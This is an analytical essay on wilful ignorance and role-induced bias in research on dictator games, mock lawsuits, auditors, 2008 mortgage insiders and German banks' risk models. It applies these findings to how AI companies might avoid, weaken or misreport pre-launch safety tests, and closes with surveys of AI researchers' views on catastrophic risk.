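The Huntington's test gives people information about themselves. A safety test can also show developers what a product would do to other people. This gives them a different reason to avoid finding out, because people who don't know they are causing harm can go on thinking of themselves as decent.

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied wilful ignorance with a game in which one player chose between $6 and $5. In the open version, the player knew that taking $6 would leave an anonymous partner with $1, and that taking $5 would give the partner $5. In the hidden version, the player didn't know whether the partner's payments were the same or swapped. If they were swapped, taking $6 would do no harm. The player could find out for free by clicking a button.

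According to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, 26 percent of players took the $6 in the open version and 63 percent did in the hidden one. In the hidden version, 44 percent never clicked. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair in the open game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

Other researchers have repeated the game many times. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, pooled 14 published studies and found that 45 percent of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, though the rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent across studies. They also list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some involving donations. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews, in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, found that about two-thirds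 of players avoided the information. Hiding the information raised selfish choices by about 21 percentage points when the partner supported the opposing party and by about 32 points when the partner supported the player's own party.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the largest analysis, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when everyone received it. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two members of the team, gives the rates as 39 percent and 55 percent, respectively.

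### How much of it is avoidance?

Some players may not have bothered to click. A player who doesn't know the partner's payments has no reason to take $5 over $6, so an inattentive player will look selfish too.

Vu and Leib, writing in Scientific American, accept that some players may have missed the button but argue that carelessness cannot fully explain the players' ignorance. Players who chose to learn the payments were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than players who were shown them automatically. If ignorance were only accidental, the two groups should have behaved alike.

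That argument rules out inattention as the only cause, but some players may also have been indifferent. Players who would take the $6 whatever it did to their partner have no use for the information. If they don't click, the players who do will be more generous on average. Inattention can explain why selfish choices became more common, but indifference cannot, because indifferent players would have been selfish anyway. A mixture of inattentive and indifferent players could therefore produce both results, even if nobody wanted an excuse.

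Some evidence does suggest that players stay ignorant to excuse selfish choices. Grossman and Hua report that players readily click to find out when ignorance would give them no excuse, which inattentive players would have no reason to do. To measure how much excuses matter, Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, altered the game so that players had no image to protect. In an early version of the paper, with 4,626 participants, they found that 66 to 81 percent of the avoidance remained. They also saw signs of laziness, confusion, inattention, and a wish to avoid bad news or an awkward choice between people.

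*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of why people avoid information. The same 878 people played several versions of a decision task over ten days. In one version, they divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fair and an efficient way to divide it between two charities, so they had no selfish choice to excuse. In a third, one option was simply better for a charity, so inattention was the likely reason for not looking.

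People stayed ignorant 22.5 percent of the time when their own money was at stake, 20.4 percent when choosing between fairness and efficiency, and 13.5 percent when one option was better. In the version with their own money at stake, 40.8 percent of the ignorant choices came from people who avoided information only in that version, as someone seeking an excuse would. Another 33.3 percent came from people who never looked in any version, and 18.9 percent from people who looked only when there was no difficult choice to make.

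The figure of 40.8 percent is probably too high. Many of these people also took the selfish option when they could see the consequences, so they may not have needed an excuse. Counting only those who were generous when informed and selfish when ignorant reduces it to 21.2 percent. Pesch and colleagues get 9 percent using Exley and Kessler's simpler method. All these figures depend on inferring motives from patterns of choice, but even by the highest estimate, excuses explain less than half of the ignorance.

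Inattention should matter less among people whose job is to test for danger. In a large company, though, a test may not be run because each team assumes another is responsible for it.

### Dread and excuses call for different remedies

Making a test cheaper does little for people who dread the result. Oster and colleagues cite Rebecca Thornton's study in Malawi, in which 20 percent of people did not collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to. Oster and colleagues suggest emphasising what people could do with the information. This fits the testing rates, which are about 60 percent for breast and ovarian cancer genes in affected families and under 10 percent for Huntington's, although the diseases differ in other ways. An AI team that dreads a bad result might also find it easier to run the test if it had a workable safeguard ready.

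The same advice could backfire with someone who wants an excuse. That person avoids the information because it would create an obligation, and reminding them of everything they could do about a bad result makes the obligation clearer. Grossman and Hua report that people seek more information when it is less likely to make them feel morally obliged. Cost also seems to matter more here, because players avoid information less when it is cheaper.

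Making ignorance harder to excuse helps most. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when players had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they saw the payments unless they opted out. An AI company could do the same by automatically sending test results to everyone who must approve a launch, which would also help with inattention. Other people's reactions can undermine this approach, since Bartling, Engl and Weber found in an experiment that ignorance still offers some protection from blame. Managers will have less reason to stay ignorant if their board treats a failure to ask as seriously as a decision to ignore the answer.

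Oster and colleagues stress that a person who declines the Huntington's test may be making the best choice for themselves. They add that the case for more testing is stronger when ignorance endangers others, as with an infectious disease. An AI developer's ignorance is closer to the infectious disease case. Compulsory testing would work against either motive if the test is strong enough to find the problem.

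### What avoidance would look like in an AI company

Suppose an AI company plans to find out, before launch, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows three ways the company could avoid a clear answer, though it might also do any of them for innocent reasons.

| What happens | Innocent explanation | Record that would suggest avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| The team postpones the test until after launch | Testers were busy, or the model was still changing | Equally demanding tests that promised good news ran on time |
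| The team uses a test too weak to find the problem | No valid test exists, or a stronger one costs too much | Staff proposed a stronger, affordable test and nobody gave a reason for rejecting it |
| Nobody writes the result down | The run was informal, or a fault spoiled it | Good results from equally informal runs went into the files |

Shortages of money, time and good methods should hold up tests likely to bring good news as well as those likely to bring bad news. The tests compared must be similarly difficult, because a weapons test may need rare experts and tight security. A company's response would be more revealing if a competent outside group offered to run the test quickly and for free. If the company refused, it could not cite cost, though it might still have legitimate concerns about secrecy.

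A weak test could appeal to people with either motive. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate medical test might attract more people because it would leave them some hope. For someone who wants an excuse, a weak test may be better than none, since the company can truthfully say that it looked. A team that honestly lacks a good test would probably say so and treat a pass as weak evidence. It could also try the test on a model already known to have the dangerous ability, to see whether the test detects it. If engineers give the model extra tools and repeated attempts when measuring abilities the company wants to advertise, but not in the weapons test, they know how to bring out its best performance and chose not to do so for the weapons test.

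Leaving a test result unrecorded is different from declining to find out, because whoever saw the result is no longer ignorant. The omission keeps senior managers, regulators or a future court from learning about it. This suggests that someone who understands the risk is concealing it, unless managers had indicated that they would rather not know.

An outsider could separate dread from excuse-seeking by looking at how the team treats a rival's model. A team that dreads learning that such systems are dangerous should be reluctant to test either model, while a team that wants an excuse should be happy to test the rival's, because a bad result there would not oblige it to delay. Inattentive teams would neglect both, and teams short of money would probably test their own first.

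A company's promise to run a test later is weak evidence that it is willing to do so, since people are much more likely to say they would take a genetic test than to take one. A dated list of planned tests would be better evidence if the company specified in advance which results would delay the launch and explained any decision to drop or weaken a test. Without such a list, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company was avoiding the results or was badly organised.

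## Same evidence, different roles: mock lawsuits and auditors

A company that runs every planned test must still decide what the results mean, and some of its staff will have the job of arguing for release. To study how such a job affects judgment, researchers have given people identical evidence and randomly assigned them to opposing sides.

### The motorcycle case

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer based an experiment on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver, and each knew the other had the same pages. Each then predicted how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, and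 earned $1 for coming within $5,000 of the answer. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 of real money. Each five minutes without a deal cost both of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the judge's award of $30,560.

The roles were assigned at random, so the two sides' predictions should have matched on average. When the team first used the case, in 1993, the motorcyclists predicted an award $14,527 higher than the drivers did. Pairs whose predictions differed more were also less likely to settle. This correlation did not prove that biased predictions prevented settlement, because a stubborn person might both expect a favourable ruling and refuse to compromise.

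In the 1995 experiment, the team therefore varied when people learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file. Others learned it just before bargaining, after they had read the file and made their predictions. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of pairs who learned them late. The two sides' predictions differed only when people had known their roles while reading.

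People who learned their role late had no side to favour when they made their predictions, so the lack of a gap between those predictions is unsurprising. Their success in settling is more informative. Once bargaining began, they had as much money at stake as everyone else, yet they seem to have kept much of the neutral view they formed while reading. Wanting to win apparently biases people mostly while they are taking in the evidence.

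The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. Their statistical analysis of the new data supported the hypothesis that the timing has no effect more than the hypothesis that it does. They still consider the replication successful, and found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully explained the link between knowing one's role and failing to settle.

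Robert Lund had already studied the evidence as an engineer when, the night before the Challenger launch, his superior told him to put on his management hat. If the timing of a role does matter, this late change might have altered his recommendation more than his private view of the danger, although he had worked for the contractor all along.

### Attempts to correct the bias

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that warning people about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. People who were warned expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

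A reminder to be neutral did not work any better with law students. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed predictions by 391 students who had argued an insider-trading case in class in groups of three, with one student acting for the government, one for the defendant and one as a judge. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win in the Supreme Court, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The judges' predictions fell in between. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. In two of the classes, half the students first read a message reminding them that they had been advocates and asking for the view of a "neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect on their predictions.

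Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. Half of them had to list these weaknesses before making their predictions.

| Average result | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
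| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The experiment was small, with nine of 26 pairs failing to settle without the list and one of 23 failing with it. The instructions also told motorcyclists that awards are often lower than they expect, and told drivers the opposite, so some students may have just moved their predictions in the suggested direction. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the earlier warning failed. Babcock and colleagues also cite studies in which listing counterarguments reduced other errors, such as general overconfidence.

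A smaller gap shows that the two sides agreed more, not that they were more accurate. A release team that lists the weaknesses in its own safety case might correct its estimate too much or too little, and it would have no opponent's prediction to compare with its own.

### Auditors and hired advisers

The lawsuits involved students, but the first study in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) involved 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors judged five hypothetical cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

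These auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the experiment could not show what they privately believed, and some may have given the answer they thought the job called for.

To separate advisers' beliefs from their duty to clients, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with 112 people who were not professional auditors. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave a private valuation that only the experimenters saw. They earned $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. One experiment varied how the advisers were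 paid for helping their clients, and the other varied how well the advisers knew their clients.

| Average private valuation, in millions | Buyer's side | Seller's side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers, experiment on pay | $9.8 | $17.6 |
| Advisers, experiment on personal ties | $11.3 | $16.5 |
| Buyers and sellers, experiment on personal ties | $11.0 | $18.4 |

The advisers seem to have believed their own slanted valuations, since an honest private estimate would have earned them more. As in the experiments on shocks and losses, a reward for accuracy did not remove the bias. The reward may have reduced it, but there was no unpaid group for comparison.

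The advisers also underestimated how far their role had swayed them. In the experiment on pay, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the experiment on personal ties, 57 percent of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 percent were right. These results fit the argument in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

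### Hope or habit?

Money alone did not explain the advisers' bias. Those paid a flat $9 were biased even though they gained nothing from it. Others received a share of their client's gains or hoped that the client would reward them with future business, but their bias was not significantly larger. With only 56 advisers divided among six combinations of side and pay, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Getting to know the client made no significant difference either.

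Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have argued for a high price find the reasons for it easier to remember, which could happen even if they weren't hoping for a high price. People may also bring their beliefs into line with what they have said to avoid feeling like hypocrites. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people give up the role and with it any motive to favour one side, as Engel and Glockner (2013) point out in *Role Induced Bias in Court*.

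An engineer who writes a model's safety case might therefore come to believe it, even without owning shares or caring much about the launch. The belief would still be distorted, but it would not necessarily be motivated optimism. Removing engineers' financial stake would not remove this source of bias. A company would do better to have someone who did not write the safety case estimate the risk.

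This also complicates one of the signs of distorted belief described at the start. If an engineer's risk estimate falls after the engineer moves from a testing team to a launch team, and the evidence has not changed, the cause could be the new stake in the launch or the new task of arguing for it. Comparing launch staff who wrote the case for release with others who wanted the launch just as much but did not write it would help separate the two causes.

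### From student bargaining to expert review

The evidence about professionals that is closest to a safety judgment comes from psychologists who assess how dangerous criminal defendants are, since they too estimate the chance of future harm. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article about settling civil lawsuits, reports that, despite their expertise, psychologists given the same case facts assigned higher risk scores when they believed the prosecution had hired them than when they believed the defence had.

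Field evidence suggests the same bias but is harder to interpret. Spamann cites a 2010 study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues in which practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases tended to favour their own side. Lawyers can choose whom they represent, though, so selection might explain some of this. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards that also found self-serving views of what was fair. Autor notes that these negotiators' statements may have been strategic and so may not have reflected what they believed.

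Experience may not correct the bias. Babcock and colleagues think that a negotiator would have to lose at trial many times to recognize the bias, and even then might blame the judges. AI safety reviewers get even less feedback, because their forecasts can go unchecked for years.

More time with the evidence may not reduce the bias either. Spamann cites Eigen and Listokin's study of mock appeals, in which law students were biased towards their assigned side after a median of more than 30 hours' work. In Spamann's own data, the bias was slightly weaker among students who had their roles for five days than among those who received them half an hour before the argument. But the two groups were in different classes and read different materials, so the comparison is weak.

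A mock lawsuit still differs from a release decision in important ways. The students played for a few dollars or part of a grade and would soon learn the single right answer. Safety reviewers have professional reputations to protect, which could make them more careful or more eager to defend an earlier verdict. Each side in a lawsuit also faces an opponent with the opposite bias. If everyone in a release meeting would benefit from the launch, they may all err in the same direction, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

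### Building the results into a safety review

Reviewers inside a company already know who employs them when they read the evidence, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real accident also know from the outset which side they are on. A company could still copy part of the late-role condition. Before anyone sees the results, it could decide which ones would block a launch. It could also give reviewers unlabelled results from several models, including older ones and rivals', and record their verdicts before revealing which model was awaiting release. Removing the labels would fail if reviewers could easily recognise the model from its results.

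Everyone who must approve a launch could also write out the case against it before estimating the risk. Reading someone else's objections may not be enough, since Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' case against launching Challenger and overruled it. The business students wrote their own lists, which neither their opponents nor the judge saw, so the students had no reason to leave out the worst points. Managers who expect a court or regulator to read their lists might leave those points out. Keeping the lists private would encourage candour but make it harder for outsiders to check that managers took the exercise seriously.

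Disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for these steps. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore criticise American rules that require auditors to disclose conflicts to investors. They argue that investors cannot accurately allow for a conflict they know about, and that disclosing it could make auditors more biased. Cain's dissertation on disclosure also describes many of its shortcomings. If an AI company announces that its reviewers own shares, readers learn in which direction the reviewers may be biased, but not by how much.

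A company could measure part of the problem itself by randomly assigning some staff to argue for a release and others to argue against it, then asking all of them for private risk estimates. As Spamann points out, a systematic difference between two such groups shows that at least one is wrong, even when nobody knows the true answer. The exercise would not detect any bias that both groups share, such as bias from working for the company.

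## What finance insiders did with their own money before 2008

Asking staff for their private estimates works only if they answer honestly. Economists who study the financial crisis of 2007–2008 have avoided this problem by looking at what finance workers did with their own money. Before the crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities that gave investors a share of the borrowers' repayments. When US house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and many of the securities lost their value. Many people found it hard to believe that the bankers who made them hadn't seen the danger.

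If bankers had recognized the housing bubble, we would expect them to have been careful about buying houses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by tracing the homes that bankers bought and sold.

### Buying near the peak

"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to compare the home purchases and sales of three groups from 2000 to 2010. The first group was 400 middle managers who traded or issued mortgage securities, chosen from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. The second was 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. The third was 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, were similar in age to the managers and worked in the same places.

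Home prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30 percent. A manager who expected the fall could have sold a home in time, or at least avoided buying another if the timing was unclear. Second-home purchases and moves to a more expensive home are the most useful to look at, because people tend to buy a first home at a certain stage of life whatever they think of prices.

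| Year | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The table gives the number of these purchases per 100 homeowners. The managers bought more than the analysts or the lawyers in all three years, and they were no quicker to sell. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 owners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for analysts and 6.0 for lawyers. Over the whole period, buying and selling reduced the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it reduced the analysts'.

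In the table of purchases, only the 2005 difference between managers and analysts is clearly too large to be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that the managers weren't cautious than that they were unusually eager to buy.

The insiders' home purchases suggest that they were sincerely optimistic about house prices. Someone who knowingly sells a bad product has no reason to take on more of the same risk, and buying a holiday home does nothing to persuade investors. The purchases are weaker evidence of what insiders thought of the securities. Emails that came out in later lawsuits show people in this business calling the securities garbage, but a manager could think that and still believe that house prices would never fall nationwide. *Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (Peydró, Akin and Marin, 2016) cites research showing that analysts before the crash understood how many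 foreclosures a fall in prices would cause, but thought a fall very unlikely.

### Income, local prices and choice of career

The managers may have had more to spend, since their average income, as recorded on mortgage applications, rose by 37 percent between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, while the analysts' rose by 16 percent. But managers who foresaw the crash would also have expected their bonuses to stop, and would have bought homes that were modest for their income. Instead, the average price they paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, much like the analysts' rise from 2.9 to 3.1, though the income figures are patchy and probably too low. The managers sold many of their boom-time purchases in 2007 and 2008, apparently because they had lost their jobs, which also suggests they had expected the good years to last.

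Local prices don't explain the purchases either. Los Angeles had a far bigger boom and crash than New York, so managers who saw trouble coming should have been most careful in Southern California. But in 2004–2005, managers there made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts did, compared with between five and six more in New York. The Southern California figure is based on only 52 people, though.

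The managers showed little sign of trying to leave most of the risk with their lenders. They typically borrowed about 80 percent of the price, as the other groups did, and showed little preference for states where lenders cannot pursue a defaulter's other assets. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had bet against housing in some other way, but such bets were difficult and expensive.

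Selection is harder to dismiss, because people who are confident about property may be more likely to choose a career in mortgages. Comparing the managers with the analysts, who had chosen finance but not housing, only partly addresses this. The managers bought at about the same rate as the other groups in 2000 and 2001, and a clear difference first appeared in 2002. A lasting difference in temperament should have appeared earlier, unless it only affected purchases during a boom. A better test would compare each manager's purchases before and after joining the mortgage business.

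Among 78 managers and 136 analysts who worked at the same 19 firms, the managers still bought more in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, which suggests that differences between employers don't fully explain the gap. In 2004–2005, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Hopeful or merely mistaken?

Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot show why the managers failed to see the crash coming, and that even someone who reasoned perfectly from the available information might have missed it. Two comparisons among the managers hint at a motive. Those who worked for firms that issued the securities did about 6 percentage points worse on their home trading than those who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares later fell furthest also did worse than those at the firms that held up best.

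The issuers presumably had more to gain from believing in the boom, so this is what we would expect from motivated optimism. But promoting mortgages was also the issuers' job, and in the experiments with hired advisers, arguing for one side was enough to bias people who had no financial stake in the outcome.

People can also become too optimistic by expecting recent trends to continue. Carvalho, Gao and Ma (2019), in *Loan Spreads and Credit Cycles*, found that the interest margins on large corporate loans overreacted to recent house-price growth in the places where the loan officers owned property. These lenders were experienced, and wishful thinking isn't needed to explain their error. The mortgage managers had watched prices rise for years and could have made the same mistake. It's less clear why they would have made it more than analysts in the same cities, unless working with mortgages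 every day made the rise more vivid.

Optimism seems to have affected bankers' business decisions as well as their private ones. *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* (2016) classifies US bank CEOs as overconfident or not by how they handled their own stock options. In ordinary years, banks with overconfident CEOs lent more aggressively, especially to real estate borrowers. This could also be because boards that want fast growth tend to hire optimists.

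### The executives who sold

The same method leads to a different conclusion about top executives. Peydró and colleagues studied insiders' sales of their own banks' shares between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked. Banks whose five most senior executives had sold more shares had lower stock returns in the crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in these executives' sales (a typical difference between banks) was associated with a return 7.3 percentage points lower, or 13.3 points lower at banks with above-average exposure to real estate. Sales by middle-ranking officers and independent directors did not predict returns.

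Executives sell shares for many reasons, such as needing cash, but those reasons wouldn't explain why the heaviest sellers ran the banks that later did worst. Peydró and colleagues conclude that the executives understood the risks their banks were taking.

Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found that insiders' trades in 2006 predicted their banks' returns. But insiders' trades at banks with high and low exposure to housing began to differ only in mid-2006, when house prices first fell. Insiders may therefore have reacted quickly to bad news rather than foreseen it.

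If both results are right, the middle managers were honestly mistaken, while some of their superiors knowingly took risks. Optimal expectations would predict this, because people with more control over a danger lose more by ignoring it. Senior executives also had better information, which is a simpler explanation. Either way, what a company's engineers believe about a risk is poor evidence of what its chief executive believes.

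### German banks and their own risk models

In the mortgage study, people risked their own money on a mistaken belief. By contrast, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes banks that reported low risks while apparently knowing the risks were higher.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital each loan required. The lower the chance of default a bank reported, the less capital it needed. Forty-five large banks adopted the system and moved their loans to it in batches as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, each bank estimated default risk both for loans where the estimate affected its capital requirement and for loans where it didn't.

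| Did the estimate affect the bank's capital? | Average reported chance of default, 2008–2012 | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| No | 2.62% | 2.17% |

Banks underestimated defaults when a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and overestimated them when it didn't. When different banks assessed the same firm in the same year, their estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower if capital requirements depended on them. Poor modelling is an unlikely cause, because the models that affected capital requirements were slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default.

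Banks underestimated default risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Under the capital formula, lowering a very low risk estimate slightly reduces required capital much more than lowering a high one by the same amount. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted. For every €100 of such lending without collateral, banks had to hold €1.90 of capital based on their reported estimates, whereas the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Banks short of capital also reported lower risks than better-funded banks did for the same firm.

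The interest rates suggest that banks filed low estimates with the regulator without believing them. Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on the loans they reported as safer and 7.9 percent on the others, and a bank that believed its own reports would have had little reason to charge more for the safer loans. By one of the tests set out at the start, this still looks like distorted belief, since the estimates moved with the bank's stake while the evidence stayed the same. But that test can't rule out that a bank reported a number it didn't believe.

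The low reports can therefore be explained as strategy, without any false belief. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Staff did not have to falsify anything, because the models used some subjective information, such as the quality of a firm's management, and staff could leave out their bad impressions.

The evidence from interest rates has weaknesses. The researchers had to infer the rates, and could do so for only a small share of the loans. A firm is equally likely to default whichever bank it borrows from, so one bank may charge it more than another because the collateral is worse. Different people may also price a bank's loans and run its risk models, so the modellers could have been fooling themselves even if the lenders were not.

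The estimates can also come out too low when every bank is honest, because the bank whose model happens to give a firm the lowest risk estimate will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan. This fits the findings that underestimation was worse for loans made just after the reform than for those made just before it, and that estimates for existing customers didn't fall when their loans moved to the new system. It doesn't explain why banks that were short of capital reported lower risks.

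The two studies distinguish between holding a distorted belief and publicly stating something one doesn't believe. The mortgage managers' own purchases matched their industry's optimism, which counts against deception, though their optimism may have been an honest error. The German banks' prices were inconsistent with their reports, but supervisors could not see those prices and so lacked the best evidence that something was wrong. An AI company has a similar incentive to report a low number when its own test results determine whether it must pay for expensive safeguards, and its staff could do so without deceiving themselves.

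### Reading beliefs from AI workers' choices

To use this method on AI developers, a researcher would need data on private choices that cost people money if their beliefs about the danger are wrong. The researcher would also need a comparison group with similar pay and prospects, such as engineers at software companies that don't build advanced AI.

Share sales are the easiest choices to find. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性*, from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026). Employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the total cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion by June 2026. A month later, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that almost nobody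 was willing to sell Anthropic shares on the private market.

These totals are weak evidence of what staff think of the danger. They don't show what fraction of their shares people sold, and someone whose savings are nearly all in one company has good reason to sell some whatever they believe. Staff also can't always choose when to sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* describes a plan to let existing holders sell some stock when the company went public, possibly followed by a longer-than-usual ban on sales. Cheng and colleagues preferred homes to company shares as evidence partly because loyalty affects what employees do with their employer's stock.

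Whether someone keeps or sells their shares is an especially poor guide to their beliefs about extinction, because the cash from a sale would be worthless afterwards. Selling makes more sense for someone who fears a smaller disaster that would ruin the company but spare everyone else. Giving up shares altogether, as Jacob Coxon did on leaving Anthropic, is stronger evidence of sincerity, but a person might do it on moral grounds even if they rate the risk no higher than their colleagues do.

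Retirement saving has a similar problem. If an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that money will be useless in 20 years, saving becomes less attractive by only about as much as if the annual return fell by half a percentage point. That effect would be hard to detect among the other reasons people save. An engineer who expects AI to make everyone rich also has less reason to save, so the most worried and the most hopeful staff might behave alike.

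Life insurance is no help with extinction either, but precautions against a survivable disaster would be more informative. If engineers who publicly called a model safe were privately preparing for a cyberattack that could shut down the banks, and similar engineers elsewhere were not, that would be good evidence that the first group didn't believe its own assurances.

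## What AI researchers and company leaders say about the risk

AI workers' savings and share sales are a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is, but many have stated their views directly. In its simplest form, motivated optimism predicts that people who build AI will say the risk is low, and will rate it lower than informed people with less to lose.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers given in 2024 by people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most were academics with no company affiliation, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it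 permanently and severely disempowered, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had answered a question about the same outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which a minority raised by giving very large numbers. The median may have risen less than the two surveys suggest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that researchers answer differently worded questions about extinction, and one wording already had a median of 10 percent in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report that 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the wording. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group may still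 have been more willing to take part.

These surveys mainly show what people outside the big AI companies think. Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared professional groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a major machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent replied. They rated their agreement with a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), rather than giving a probability.

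| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

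Respondents in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, as motivated optimism would predict. But they were slightly less likely to think that the danger was far away or that people could always switch a bad system off. Only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily explain these differences, and few of the 14 may have worked for companies that build the most advanced systems. The safety researchers were far more worried than either group, but there were only seven or eight of them, and most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

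For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI that improves AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. The people with the most money at stake therefore tended to be more worried, the reverse of what motivated optimism would most simply predict.

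Selection could explain this, since company staff told the interviewers that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. Sceptical participants pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors. The staff could also be sincerely overrating their own work. Thaler's participants were most willing to believe news that they had performed well, and an engineer who expects AI to take over research soon is expressing a high opinion of the field as well as a fear. Motivated optimism about what AI can do would then raise the engineer's estimate of the danger.

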